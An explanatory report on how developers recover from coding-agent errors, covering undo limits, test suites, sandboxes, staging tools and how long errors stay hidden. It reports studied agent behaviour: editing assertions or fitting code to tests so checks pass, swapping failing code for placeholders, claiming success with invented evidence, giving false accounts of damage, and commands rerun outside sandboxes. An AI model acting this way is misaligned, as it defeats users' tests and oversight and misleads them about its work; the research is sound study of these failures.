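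In a separate experiment, the researchers closed browser tabs that contained unsaved drafts. Reopening the tabs brought back text from plain text boxes in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Drafts in a rich-text editor came back empty in all three. The researchers set up and operated the browsers differently, so the browser itself may not explain the difference.

The researchers ran all these tests on a local machine with small artificial files and databases chosen to probe particular undo methods, so the results do not show how often recovery fails in real projects. The text variants in the file, git and database tests gave identical outcomes, which makes the 32 observations on git and SQLite closer to 16 separate results. The tests also did not cover simultaneous edits, because the later writer always finished before the undo began. Still, the merge and later-commit tests are two counterexamples,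 both for git, to the claim that an undo always restores everything.

### Actions that a restore can repeat

A restore doesn't undo an agent's actions in outside services, and the agent can repeat them. Suppose the developer in the payment example restores both the files and the conversation to their state before lunch, then asks for the upgrade again. The agent no longer has a record of running the mailing script, so it may run the script again to test the receipts, which would send 1,900 customers a second false notice.

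*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 agent frameworks and coding assistants and found reports of problems with the side effects of tool calls in all of them. It counted at least 45 issues, from one each for OpenHands and Vercel AI to eight or more for LangGraph. When a user resumes a paused LangGraph agent, tools can run a second time. In CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, whole teams ran twice and sent emails again. Google warns users of its Agent Development Kit that rewinding cannot undo effects outside the agent. In the coding assistant Cursor, undoing one agent's work also reverted the work of unrelated agents. None of the 12 guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

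The counts come largely from bug reports and forum posts, so they do not measure how often users meet the problem, and a popular framework may attract more reports. Several of the issues do not involve restoring a checkpoint. The Claude Code issues include a tool that ran twice after the user approved it, and the issues for the automation tool n8n concern retries that charged customers again. The survey supports the claim that agent frameworks lack general protection against duplicate actions more strongly than the claim that restores often cause them.

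Claude Code and Cline both let a user restore the files and keep the conversation. The agent then still has a record of its outside actions, such as sending an email, and is less likely to repeat them. But if the agent has misunderstood the task, Cline's documentation recommends restoring the conversation too, which removes that record. The user then has to notice which outside actions the agent has already taken and tell it about them.

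## What a test suite catches and what it lets through

Restoring an earlier version helps only once someone notices that the current one is wrong. For code, the first sign is often a failing test, and Wu and colleagues found that 38% of the developers they surveyed rely on automated tests. A passing suite means that the program gave the expected results for the inputs in the tests. It is weak evidence about other inputs and no evidence about anything else the agent did.

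### Three conditions for catching a fault

A test catches a fault only if all three of these conditions hold.

1. The test runs the faulty code.
2. The fault changes the result for the input that the test uses.
3. An assertion, the line that makes a test fail on an unexpected result, compares that result with the right value.

Suppose the shop in the payment example gives a full refund up to and including day 14 after a purchase, and half the price after that. The developer asks an agent for a function that calculates the refund in cents, and the agent writes this:

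```python
def refund_cents(price_cents, days):
    if days < 14:
        return price_cents
    return price_cents // 2
```

The comparison should be `days <= 14`. As it stands, a customer who returns a €20 item on day 14 gets €10 back. The project has two tests:

```python
assert refund_cents(2000, 3) == 2000
assert refund_cents(2000, 30) == 1000
```

Both pass. Together they run every line of the function, so a coverage report, which shows the lines that tests run, would give it 100%. But on days 3 and 30 the wrong comparison leads to the same refund as the right one. Only day 14 separates them, so the developer needs a third test:

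```python
assert refund_cents(2000, 14) == 2000
```

The function returns 1000, so the test fails. The expected value matters as much as the input. A test that used day 14 but checked only that the refund was above zero would pass. A test that expected 1000 because its author took the value from the code instead of the refund policy would also pass.

A failing test doesn't prove that the code is wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that tests in open-source projects can be too strict because developers write them to validate one specific change, so another correct solution may fail.

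### Which errors get through

The table sorts an agent's errors by how a typical test suite treats them.

| Kind of error | Example in the shop | Does the test suite catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Broken existing behaviour | The basket total is wrong after the upgrade | Usually, if the behaviour already has a test |
| Misread requirement | Day 14 counts as too late for a full refund | Only if a test states the rule correctly |
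| Security flaw | A customer can request a refund on someone else's order | Only if a test attempts the abuse |
| Needless complexity | Three new files for one refund rule | No, because the results are the same |
| Change beyond the request | The agent also changes how invoices round prices | Only if a test covers invoice rounding |
| Side effect outside the code | The agent deletes `disputes.csv` or emails customers | No |

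*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) measures how many faults different tests catch. It uses mutation testing, which plants small artificial bugs in a program and counts how many make a test fail. The study draws on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks based on real problems in open-source Python projects, each with tests that a solution must pass. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu planted 1,962 bugs in agents' solutions to 271 of these tasks, using only solutions that had passed the benchmark's tests.

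The projects' existing tests in the same files caught 45.6% of the bugs, while the benchmark's own tests for each task caught 77.1%. The existing tests did worse partly because they predate the change and can't check behaviour that did not exist yet. But the same limitation applies when a developer asks an agent for something new and then runs her old test suite.

Goel and colleagues also looked for changes beyond the request. They undid each piece of an agent's solution in turn and reran the benchmark's tests, counting the piece as unneeded if the tests still passed. On average, 11% of the pieces in a solution were unneeded. Of the unneeded pieces they examined, 89% changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising or hiding an error on similar inputs. Developers' own solutions contain unneeded code too. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less of it than the developers who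 had solved the same problems, but under a stricter check that also compared behaviour, the agents left slightly more on average.

A further experiment comes closer to everyday use, where developers don't have a benchmark's tests. The researchers took 2,495 solutions and deleted every piece of code whose removal left both the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests passing. About 11% of the trimmed solutions then failed the benchmark's tests. In those cases, a required behaviour was missing even though the tests available to a developer had passed.

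Security flaws get through a test suite because the program still works normally for honest users, but developers can write tests for them. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe a healthcare platform that a woman without formal software training built with coding agents. They compared its automated checks with 84 items from four outside security references that she had not consulted. The checks covered 69 of the items, but Ferris and Bonilla do not take this as proof that the platform is secure.

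Tests of the code can't reveal that an agent deleted a personal file or sent an email, because they check the program as it is now, not what the agent did earlier. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks whose scope Zhong and colleagues could determine, 42% involved harm outside the project folder, such as damage to system files or leaked secrets.

### When the agent writes or edits the tests

Agents now write tests routinely. Of the SWE-bench Verified solutions that Goel and colleagues studied, 81.5% edited a test file. The added tests caught 68.1% of the planted bugs, more than the existing tests did. They also caught about a fifth of the bugs that the benchmark's tests missed, so asking an agent for tests is useful.

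An agent can bring the same misunderstanding to both the code and the test. If it believes that day 14 is too late for a full refund, it may write a test that expects 1000 cents on that day. The test passes, and it will fail if someone later corrects the function. Mutation testing would count this test as a success, because it fails when `<` becomes `<=`. The 68.1% measures how well agents' tests detect changes to the code, not whether they expect the right values. The expected values in this study were probably mostly right, since every solution had already passed independent tests.

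A test that fails before a fix and passes afterwards can detect the fault, while one that has only ever passed may just repeat what the code does. Goel and colleagues found that agents wrote most of their tests after the fix, and that few runs showed a test failing first.

Agents also use more mocks, which are stand-ins that return a preset answer in place of a real component. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of agents' commits changed test files, against 13% of other commits. Among the commits that changed test files, 36% of the agents' commits added mocks, against 26% of the others. Mocks have good uses, such as testing a receipt without emailing a customer. But if a mock of the payment library returns "refund accepted" for any amount, the test will pass even when the shop sends 20 cents instead of €20.

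An agent can also make a failing test pass by changing the test. Zhong and colleagues cite three reports of agents that altered assertions instead of fixing the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that agents changed at least one test file in 472 of 1,259 performance fixes (37%). An earlier study of human-written performance fixes found 15%, though the projects differed.

Researchers read the 472 fixes to see how the agent had changed the tests. In 56% the agent only added new tests, in 25% it only modified existing ones, and in 19% it did both. So 44% modified existing tests, which can hide a fault. Only three fixes removed tests.

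Many of the changes agents make to test files are legitimate. Most of the test files that OpenAI's Codex changed were "golden files" in a single project. A golden file stores the output of an earlier version, and the test passes if the new output matches it. Regenerating the file is correct when the output was supposed to change, but it also makes the test accept any mistake in the new output. Because the count of changed test files includes legitimate updates, it doesn't show how often agents weaken a test just to make it pass.

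The agent can also leave the tests alone and fit the code to them. In the refund function, it could add a line that returns 2000 when the price is 2000 and the day is 14. All three tests would pass, but a customer returning a €21 item on day 14 would still get only half the price back. *TestJack* (2026), a paper on auditing coding benchmarks, lists special cases like this among the signs that code has been fitted to its tests, along with constants copied from the tests, code that detects whether a test is running, and a catch-all that raises the expected error whatever has gone wrong. It suggests changing the special input slightly, as with the €21 item here, to see whether the code still works.

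The operator of the healthcare platform developed a similar habit. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told Ferris and Bonilla. She had failures recreated to confirm that the matching checks caught them. In the shop, this would mean changing `<=` back to `<` and checking that the day-14 test fails.

She also found that some checks had stopped running. One audit had stopped without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so if 10 of 100 checks had stopped and the other 90 had passed, it would have shown 100%. This is a single case, and the operator helped create the system she described, but the researchers compared her account with project records where they could.

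### Changes that pass the tests but not the maintainers

Maintainers decide which changes an open-source project accepts, and they receive each proposed change as a pull request (PR). In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, examined whether maintainers would accept agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. It had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written PRs.

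The maintainers knew that the changes had passed automated tests, but METR did not tell them who had written each one. As a baseline, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. Standards evidently vary between reviewers or over time. Even after adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' test-passing changes.

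Some of the changes that maintainers rejected had passed the tests even though they did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which tests don't measure, and a solo developer might accept those. METR also estimated how long a person needs for tasks that a model solves half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant approval by the maintainers, though these estimates rest on a narrow range of task lengths.

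The study covered an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. These models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and current models may do better. METR found that the step from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. The agents had one attempt each, while human contributors normally revise their work after feedback, and METR does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks.

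### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

The best-documented success for tests as a check on agents is the conversion of Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate its 535,496 lines, not counting comments, in 11 days in May 2026. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. Sumner is not a neutral witness, since Anthropic owns Bun and he works there and used a pre-release Anthropic model, but his post is unusually specific about what went wrong.

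Bun's test suite was well suited to checking the rewrite. It was in TypeScript, a third language, so the same tests could run against the old and the new version. On Linux it had about 60,000 tests with 1.39 million assertions. The goal was also simple to state, because the new program had to behave like the old one. When an agent adds a feature, by contrast, no existing test describes what the feature should do.

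Once the translated code could run, groups of agents worked through the failing tests. Two days after the first complete run on the test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code into the project's main version when the whole suite passed on all six platforms. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he checked by hand that the tests were really running.

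That count doesn't include edited tests. One test expected an error on data nested 25,000 levels deep, but the Rust version needed less memory and read the data successfully. Either the test or the program had to change, and changing the test would have been reasonable.

In addition to the tests, two other instances of Claude reviewed each piece of work with instructions to find faults, and they caught memory errors in code that had compiled. Sumner also read much of the code himself and sometimes had to correct the process. When he told the agents to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced functions that failed to compile with empty placeholders. The compiler accepted the placeholders, and a weak test suite would have too.

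By the time of his post in July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked before the conversion and no longer did, and his team had fixed them all. Two of them show how faults got past a million assertions. In one, a line of code that the program needed was inside a `debug_assert!`, a check that Rust leaves out of the version users receive. Page reloading in Bun's development server therefore broke for some users but worked in the debug version, where a test could not have exposed the fault. In the other, a leftover placeholder number lowered the limit on stored filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects reached the new limit, but a test would have needed more than 270,000 filenames to do so.

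After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of security review and addressed the findings. It also began feeding generated inputs to Bun's parsers around the clock, which led to about 15 further fixes. The company Prisma ran the new version in production and found that it behaved better than the previous stable release, but still wanted people to review the translated code.

Sumner wrote his post while the Rust version was still a preview for most users. The stable release, version 1.4.0, exposed more problems. The notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), published on 4 September, list at least 14 fixes for regressions in 1.4.0. For example, some network requests with a time limit of four seconds or less stopped too early, and computers on certain private networks could no longer find each other by name. Bun does not say how many of these regressions came from the conversion, and version 1.4 contained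 many other changes, so it is unknown how many errors the test suite let through.

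## Sandboxes and changes held back for review

A sandbox limits what an agent's mistakes can affect, while rollback repairs the damage afterward. In the payment example, a sandbox without network access would have stopped the emails but not the deletion of `disputes.csv`, which was inside the project folder.

With staging, the agent works on what looks like the real files, but its changes reach the originals only when the user accepts them.

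### Common forms of isolation

The lightest form is a sandbox around shell commands. Claude Code has one, but it is off by default. Once the user turns it on, commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. A command that needs a new network address needs approval from the user or, in auto mode, from the classifier. According to Anthropic, the agent's file-editing tools and the helper programs that connect it to other services run outside this sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a required package is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it.

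A container runs the agent and its tools in an environment with its own view of the files. The user normally connects the project folder to the container, and the agent can change or delete anything in that folder. A virtual machine adds a separate operating system. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes this as the strongest separation but the most work to set up. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on a lighter alternative, notes that the start-up overhead of containers and small virtual machines becomes noticeable when an agent runs many short commands.

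A git worktree is a second working copy of the project in its own folder, usually on its own branch. It keeps the agent's edits away from the files the developer is using, and she can review the branch before merging it. Git puts only tracked files into a new worktree, so `disputes.csv` would have stayed in the original folder while the agent tidied the copy. But commands run in a worktree can still reach the rest of the disk and the network. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that one of them, OpenCode, uses "sandbox" in its code to mean a worktree.

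The same study rates Codex's sandbox the most serious of the eleven. Codex makes the `.git` folder read-only even when the agent may write to the rest of the project. This protects the history that a later rollback depends on, since an agent with ordinary write access could delete it.

*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) describes a way to protect the shared git history. The agent runs in a container and pushes to a gateway instead of the central git server. The gateway holds back the agent's changes, so a forced push would not overwrite colleagues' work on the central server. The user checks the combined result instead of every small commit.

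| Form | What it limits | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around shell commands | Where commands can write and connect | The project folder, and anything the agent's other tools can reach |
| Container or virtual machine | What the whole agent can reach | Connected folders, any passwords inside, and permitted network addresses |
| Git worktree | Which copy of the project the agent normally edits | The rest of the disk, the network and the git history that the copies share |
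| Git gateway | Changes to the central repository | Everything that does not pass through git |

File limits mainly protect the user's computer, while network limits protect the data inside the sandbox and other people's systems. When Anthropic introduced its sandbox, it claimed that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. Anthropic is more cautious in its comparison of sandbox forms, where it warns that an agent with any network access can still leak whatever it can read. In 2026, laboratories reported that agents had reached live systems from tests that were supposed to be isolated.

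### Too strict and too loose

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, including losses, demonstrated attacks and design flaws. They counted 41 in which the sandbox did not fit the work. Some sandboxes blocked test suites, builds or access to the graphics processor. Others allowed harm within their limits, such as deleting project files or leaking a password the user had shared with the sandbox.

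When a sandbox blocks a command, many agents offer to run it again without the sandbox. This lets legitimate work continue, but it brings back the approval prompt, which shows the user the command but not its effects. Zhong and colleagues conclude that repeated offers lead users to turn the sandbox off. In Claude Code, if the user has pre-approved a command, it can run again outside the sandbox without a prompt. A strict mode disables retries outside the sandbox.

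The 41 reports show how sandboxes can fail, but not how many people abandon them. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 80 people and found that fewer than 40% of those who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. He recruited them through his own contacts, a startup community and a university course, and describes the result as an informal signal. He also developed a sandbox meant to be easier to use, so he had an interest in the finding. More than half of Wu and colleagues' respondents restricted what the agent could access, but such restrictions can be much weaker than a sandbox.

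Sandboxing is difficult partly because a user has to set the limits before knowing what the task will need. Installing a library may require writing to a folder outside the project, and a container has to be recreated to give the agent access to another folder. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, found that agents without containers take very different approaches to safety, with no common standard.

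### How YoloFS holds changes back

Zhong and colleagues built the YoloFS filesystem to let an agent run freely while the user can still reject what it did. A filesystem is the part of an operating system that stores and finds files, and "YOLO mode" is a common nickname for running an agent without permission prompts. YoloFS sits between the agent and the real files across the whole disk, so it also covers untracked files and files outside the project.

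When the agent changes a file, YoloFS writes the new version to a separate store and leaves the original unchanged. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS only marks it as missing in the agent's view. If the agent in the payment example deleted `disputes.csv`, later commands would no longer find the file, but it would still be on the developer's disk.

After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS keeps the abandoned attempt in its log, so the user can inspect it later and the agent can go back to it if undoing it was a mistake. Each snapshot adds only a mark to the log, plus a new copy of any file that the agent changes again. OverlayFS, a Linux filesystem that others have used for staging, needs a new layer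 for every snapshot and failed at about 50 snapshots in the researchers' test.

Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS also asks the user before certain accesses, by default those to her home folder. The prompt shows the file and the operation instead of the command. In the earlier example of a malicious build component, the user would see a request to read her private login key, which is much easier to judge than an ordinary build command. Her answer can become a rule for that file that applies to all later commands. The agent can't change the rules or approve its own requests.

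At the end, the user sees the combined changes and the accesses that YoloFS blocked. She can apply the changes to the real files, discard them or leave them waiting. The agent can't apply them. Zhong and colleagues call applying the changes a "commit", but it is separate from a git commit.

YoloFS does not hold back anything that leaves the computer. The mailing script would still have sent its 1,900 emails, and a change to a remote database would take effect at once. If the agent pushed a git commit and the user then discarded the session, the commit would disappear from her computer but remain on the server. Zhong and colleagues leave remote services to other safeguards.

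### Tests of YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues tested their own system on 11 tasks they wrote, in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. In one, a code formatter also deleted documentation. In some tasks the agent could have found the cause by reading one script, while in others the cause was inside a compiled program.

Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the remaining one. Codex's sandbox blocked the command in every task, and Codex then asked to run it outside the sandbox. The researchers did not count this as a success, because the prompt showed only the command, and a user could easily have approved it.

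With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks without being told to look for it. In one of these, a program meant to check code style deleted two source files, and the agent returned to the previous snapshot. In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage, but the real files stayed intact until the user decided whether to apply the changes.

Hiding the cause more deeply made little difference. The three misses included a readable script and a compiled program, and in all three the damage looked like part of the job. One script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took for normal deployment. Another replaced the project's settings with production defaults, which the agent considered "safe and expected" for an installation.

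The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. A build in a large project can change thousands of files, and the harmful change may be one line in a long list. Eleven tasks are also too few to estimate the success rate reliably. Still, the result shows that a list of actual changes can reveal errors the agent missed when it looked only at the command.

The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it.

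| | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

Most of the reduction in prompts compared with Claude Code came from work inside the project, where YoloFS showed no prompts and Claude Code averaged 0.8 per task. Codex's sandbox needed as few interactions as YoloFS. The test used a version of Claude Code that predates auto mode, which prompts less often, so the reduction for a current user is probably smaller. A program answered every prompt with "allow", and the count excludes the user's review at the end.

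### AgentRewind: restoring the files and the conversation

An agent often keeps building on an early mistake because the damaged files and its wrong conclusions are still there. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by recording the project files and the agent's context (the conversation and tool results the model works from) at each step. The agent can choose an earlier point and write a note about what went wrong. AgentRewind then restores the files and context to that point and adds the note.

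Unlike YoloFS, AgentRewind lets the agent change the project directly, without waiting for the user to accept the result. It is meant to help the agent finish the task.

In one test, an agent had to repair a library for astronomical images while leaving six deliberately faulty image files unchanged. It ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote them. An agent without AgentRewind made new faulty files, but their contents did not match the originals. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before the wrong command, kept its finished repairs and completed the task.

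Zhuang and colleagues compared the methods on 82 long tasks that they had adapted from existing benchmarks, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% |
| Start over with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the context | 65.9% |
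| AgentRewind without the note | 51.2% |

Restoring only the context gave worse results than not rewinding, probably because the agent's history no longer matched the files. The same mismatch can occur when a user restores only the conversation in a coding product.

The large gain depends partly on how the test was set up. After each attempt, a hidden checker reported which requirement the agent had failed, and ordinary projects rarely have a checker that thorough. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark whose tasks the researchers did not rewrite, success rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentRewind relies on an outside check to show that the agent is stuck.

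AgentRewind also can't undo network requests or changes in outside services. It avoids repeating those made before the restored point by reading their results from its log, but the agent could repeat later ones. If the agent in the payment example sent the emails at action 31 and then returned to action 22, it could learn that the customers had already received them only from its own note. AgentRewind also doesn't restore files that contain passwords, and if the project folder is a git repository, commits the agent made there stay in the history.

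### One large review at the end

With staging, the user makes one decision about everything the agent did. Zhong and colleagues argue that she therefore makes fewer and better-informed decisions than she would with approval prompts. The list of changes is more complete than a git diff because it includes deleted untracked files and changes outside the project.

The list of changes to review can also be very long. In a speed test, YoloFS held back the changes made while setting up, building and modifying the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Applying them to the real disk took only 3.5 extra seconds, but they involved more than 100,000 files. Most were presumably copies and build output that nobody needs to read, and the user would have to find the meaningful changes among them. Most code reviewers in Wu and colleagues' survey already felt unable to keep up with agents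 by reviewing code line by line.

The errors left for this review are also likely to be harder to spot. An agent that undoes the obvious damage leaves the user with the changes that looked reasonable to it, as in the three missed tasks. The user may know that the old settings mattered, but she still has to notice one changed settings file in the list. Zhong and colleagues' experiments had no human participants, so they did not test whether people would notice.

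One bad change also complicates the decision about the rest because, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, the user applies or discards the whole session. If the list shows that `disputes.csv` is missing, the developer can ask the agent to restore the file and then review the changes again. If she discards everything, she also loses the good edits.

Delaying review can also cause conflicts. Suppose the developer corrects `refunds.py` herself while the agent's version is still on hold. Applying the agent's version later would probably overwrite her correction, because YoloFS relies on other tools to resolve conflicts between separate lines of work. Reviewing after each small task would keep the lists short and make such conflicts rarer, but the user would have to return to the agent more often.

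## How long errors stay hidden

Detection delay is the time between an agent's error and someone noticing it. If a mistake looks reasonable in the final review, people may notice it only weeks later, or never. Within a run, researchers have measured detection delay in steps. After a run, the main evidence is users' accounts of what went wrong. Once a project accepts the agent's code, the project's version history shows when developers revert, fix or rewrite it.

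### Within a run

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces how failures develop step by step, where a step is one piece of reasoning followed by one action. The researchers collected runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks whose tests check only the final result. The runs covered seven models, each in three harnesses, on the 89 tasks where all 21 combinations could be compared. Of the 1,794 valid runs, 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for the failed runs, then two people read each run independently and settled the final labels.

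The decisive error, the one that determined the failure, came at a median of step 7. The median point at which runs became unrecoverable was around step 12, and the median first visible sign of trouble was around step 16. The step 16 figure leaves out runs that never showed a sign, so it understates how long errors typically stay hidden. "Unrecoverable" means only that the agent never corrected the error after that point, so a user might still repair the result easily.

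Agents usually had little time to correct themselves. The median gap between the decisive error and the point of no recovery was one step, and 39% of the runs had no gap. A minority of runs stayed recoverable much longer, 239 of them for more than ten steps.

In one run, the agent had to build a website inside a git repository. At step 2 it searched for the repository and tried to change into its folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it had chosen the wrong folder, and over the next 16 steps it wrote every page of the site there without getting an error message. At step 23 it tried to add the finished files to git and got an error because the folder was not a repository. A person could probably have rescued the work by moving the files, but the agent failed the task.

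The most common cause of decisive errors, at 31%, was an assumption about the task or the computer that the agent had not checked. Every later step can then be sensible in itself, so nothing looks wrong until a command depends on the assumption.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a second model could catch failures as they happened. The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the beginning of a run without seeing the outcome and judged whether the run was already unrecoverable. Its alarms were correct 82% of the time, but it identified at most 28.8% of the unrecoverable cases. It flagged no more than 8.7% of failures before the run became unrecoverable.

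The monitor caught 28.8% of errors when it was given the task's main requirements and 18.2% when it was given only the task's name. The difference was largest for errors in which the agent had ignored a requirement, where including the requirements raised the share caught from 3% to 22%. A human reviewer who reads a diff without the original request probably has the same difficulty.

In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success and invented evidence for it. Most of this fabrication (84%) began at or after the point where the run became unrecoverable. The agent's closing report is therefore especially unreliable in the runs where the user most needs a warning.

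A run can still succeed after an error, and 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one. Visible error messages were about equally common in successful and failed runs, but in 92% of the successful runs the agent responded to at least one of them in time, compared with 37% of the failed runs.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of which were answering questions rather than writing software. The error that led to the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. One agent that was checking gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

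Claude labelled these 95 runs and no person checked a sample of the labels, so the exact percentages are less reliable than those of Zhao and colleagues. Both studies still suggest that evidence of an error is often available well before anyone uses it.

The runs in both studies come from older systems. Zhao and colleagues collected theirs from May 2025 onward, with models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, and no combination passed more than 45% of the tasks. Newer models fail less often, but their remaining errors may be harder to see, so the delay may have fallen less than the failure rate.

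### After a run

A user may see the damage as soon as a run ends, or only when something else depends on it. Zhong and colleagues studied when users noticed in 207 of their public reports, leaving out those that described a weakness without demonstrated harm. Among the reports that showed whether and when the user noticed, 83% of users noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. Users can discover damage late when an agent deletes code and the error messages disappear with it, which looks like a successful repair.

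Agents rarely warned of the harm. Where the reports described the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% acknowledged the harm, and 11% gave a false account, for example by inventing test results or recovery steps.

The 83% almost certainly overstates how quickly users notice errors, because a user has to notice an error before reporting it. Security researchers wrote the reports about unaware users, which typically described attacks that silently stole passwords or keys. Errors that nobody has found are not reported at all. Users who discover damage weeks later may also be less likely to report it, since they may no longer know that an agent caused it.

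An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose agents make 1,000 harmful errors. Users notice 500 at once and report 10% of them, notice 300 later and report 2% of those, and never notice the other 200. The public record then contains 50 reports of immediate discovery and six of late discovery, so 89% of the reported errors were noticed at once, compared with 50% of all errors.

The figures on agents are probably biased the other way. Users have little reason to post a complaint about an agent that notices its mistake and restores the file, so public reports overrepresent agents that didn't notice their mistakes. The 68% comes from cases that went badly enough to report, so it is weak evidence of how often agents overlook their errors in general.

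### After a project accepts the code

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, tracked merged pull requests from five coding agents in popular open-source projects. They counted a fix only if a later pull request repaired the specific change within 30 days. A language model confirmed most of the fixes, and a human who checked a sample of the confirmed fixes agreed with 90% of them.

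In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked every line added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026 and classified the commits that later changed those lines. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) used 854,139 lines from 215 projects to test how much the results depend on the method. They separated Devin, to which developers hand over whole tasks, from agents that developers supervise more closely, such as GitHub Copilot.

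| Measure | Agent code | Human code | Time after merging | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that received a confirmed fix | 3.7% | 2.3% | 30 days | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues |
| Lines changed by a bug fix | 4.0% | 2.7% | 180 days | Xia and Miller |
| Lines changed for any reason | 8.3% for supervised agents, 12.0% for Devin | 9.6% | 14 days | Rahman and colleagues |
| Lines still unchanged at the end of the study | 75.8% | 65.6% | Up to 13 months | Xia and Miller |

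Agent code needed more fixes than human code, yet more of it survived unchanged. This is possible because developers also change code to add features or tidy it, and such changes made up a smaller share of the changes to agent code. The agent-written lines were also younger on average, so they had less time to change. When Xia and Miller compared code within the same projects and adjusted for its age, agent and human lines changed at similar rates overall, but the rate of corrective changes was 49% higher for agent lines (95% confidence interval 5% to 112%).

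Code survival is a poor measure of quality because code with a hidden error survives too. In the payment example, the faulty line in `refunds.py` would count as surviving code until a customer complained and the developer corrected it.

Survival figures also depend heavily on the method. Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of the analysis on the same code. For supervised agents, almost none showed that developers changed agent code sooner than human code. For Devin, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed this when the researchers treated every line as independent, but only three did when the calculation accounted for one commit often changing many lines in a project. *Will It Survive? (2026)*, an earlier study of this code, suggests that such choices of method may partly explain why published results conflict.

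Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted fixes that arrived within 30 days and found that half came in the first week, which is still far longer than a laboratory session. Their count would miss a fault that surfaced in the third month. Their sample of agent pull requests ended in July 2025, so it covers only early versions of these agents. Xia and Miller followed code for longer and also found that corrections accumulate fastest in the first few weeks.

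Security weaknesses may stay hidden longer. Xia and Miller ran automatic scanners over each commit and found 51% more high-severity warnings per line of source code in agents' commits than in human ones. Security fixes were only 20% more frequent for agent code, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the warnings were probably false alarms, but others may point to real weaknesses that nobody had yet noticed or repaired.

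### What a flat revert rate can mean

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the level in early 2025. About 90% of the company's pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

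The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to fix a bug in the same project than to add a new feature. The researchers interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

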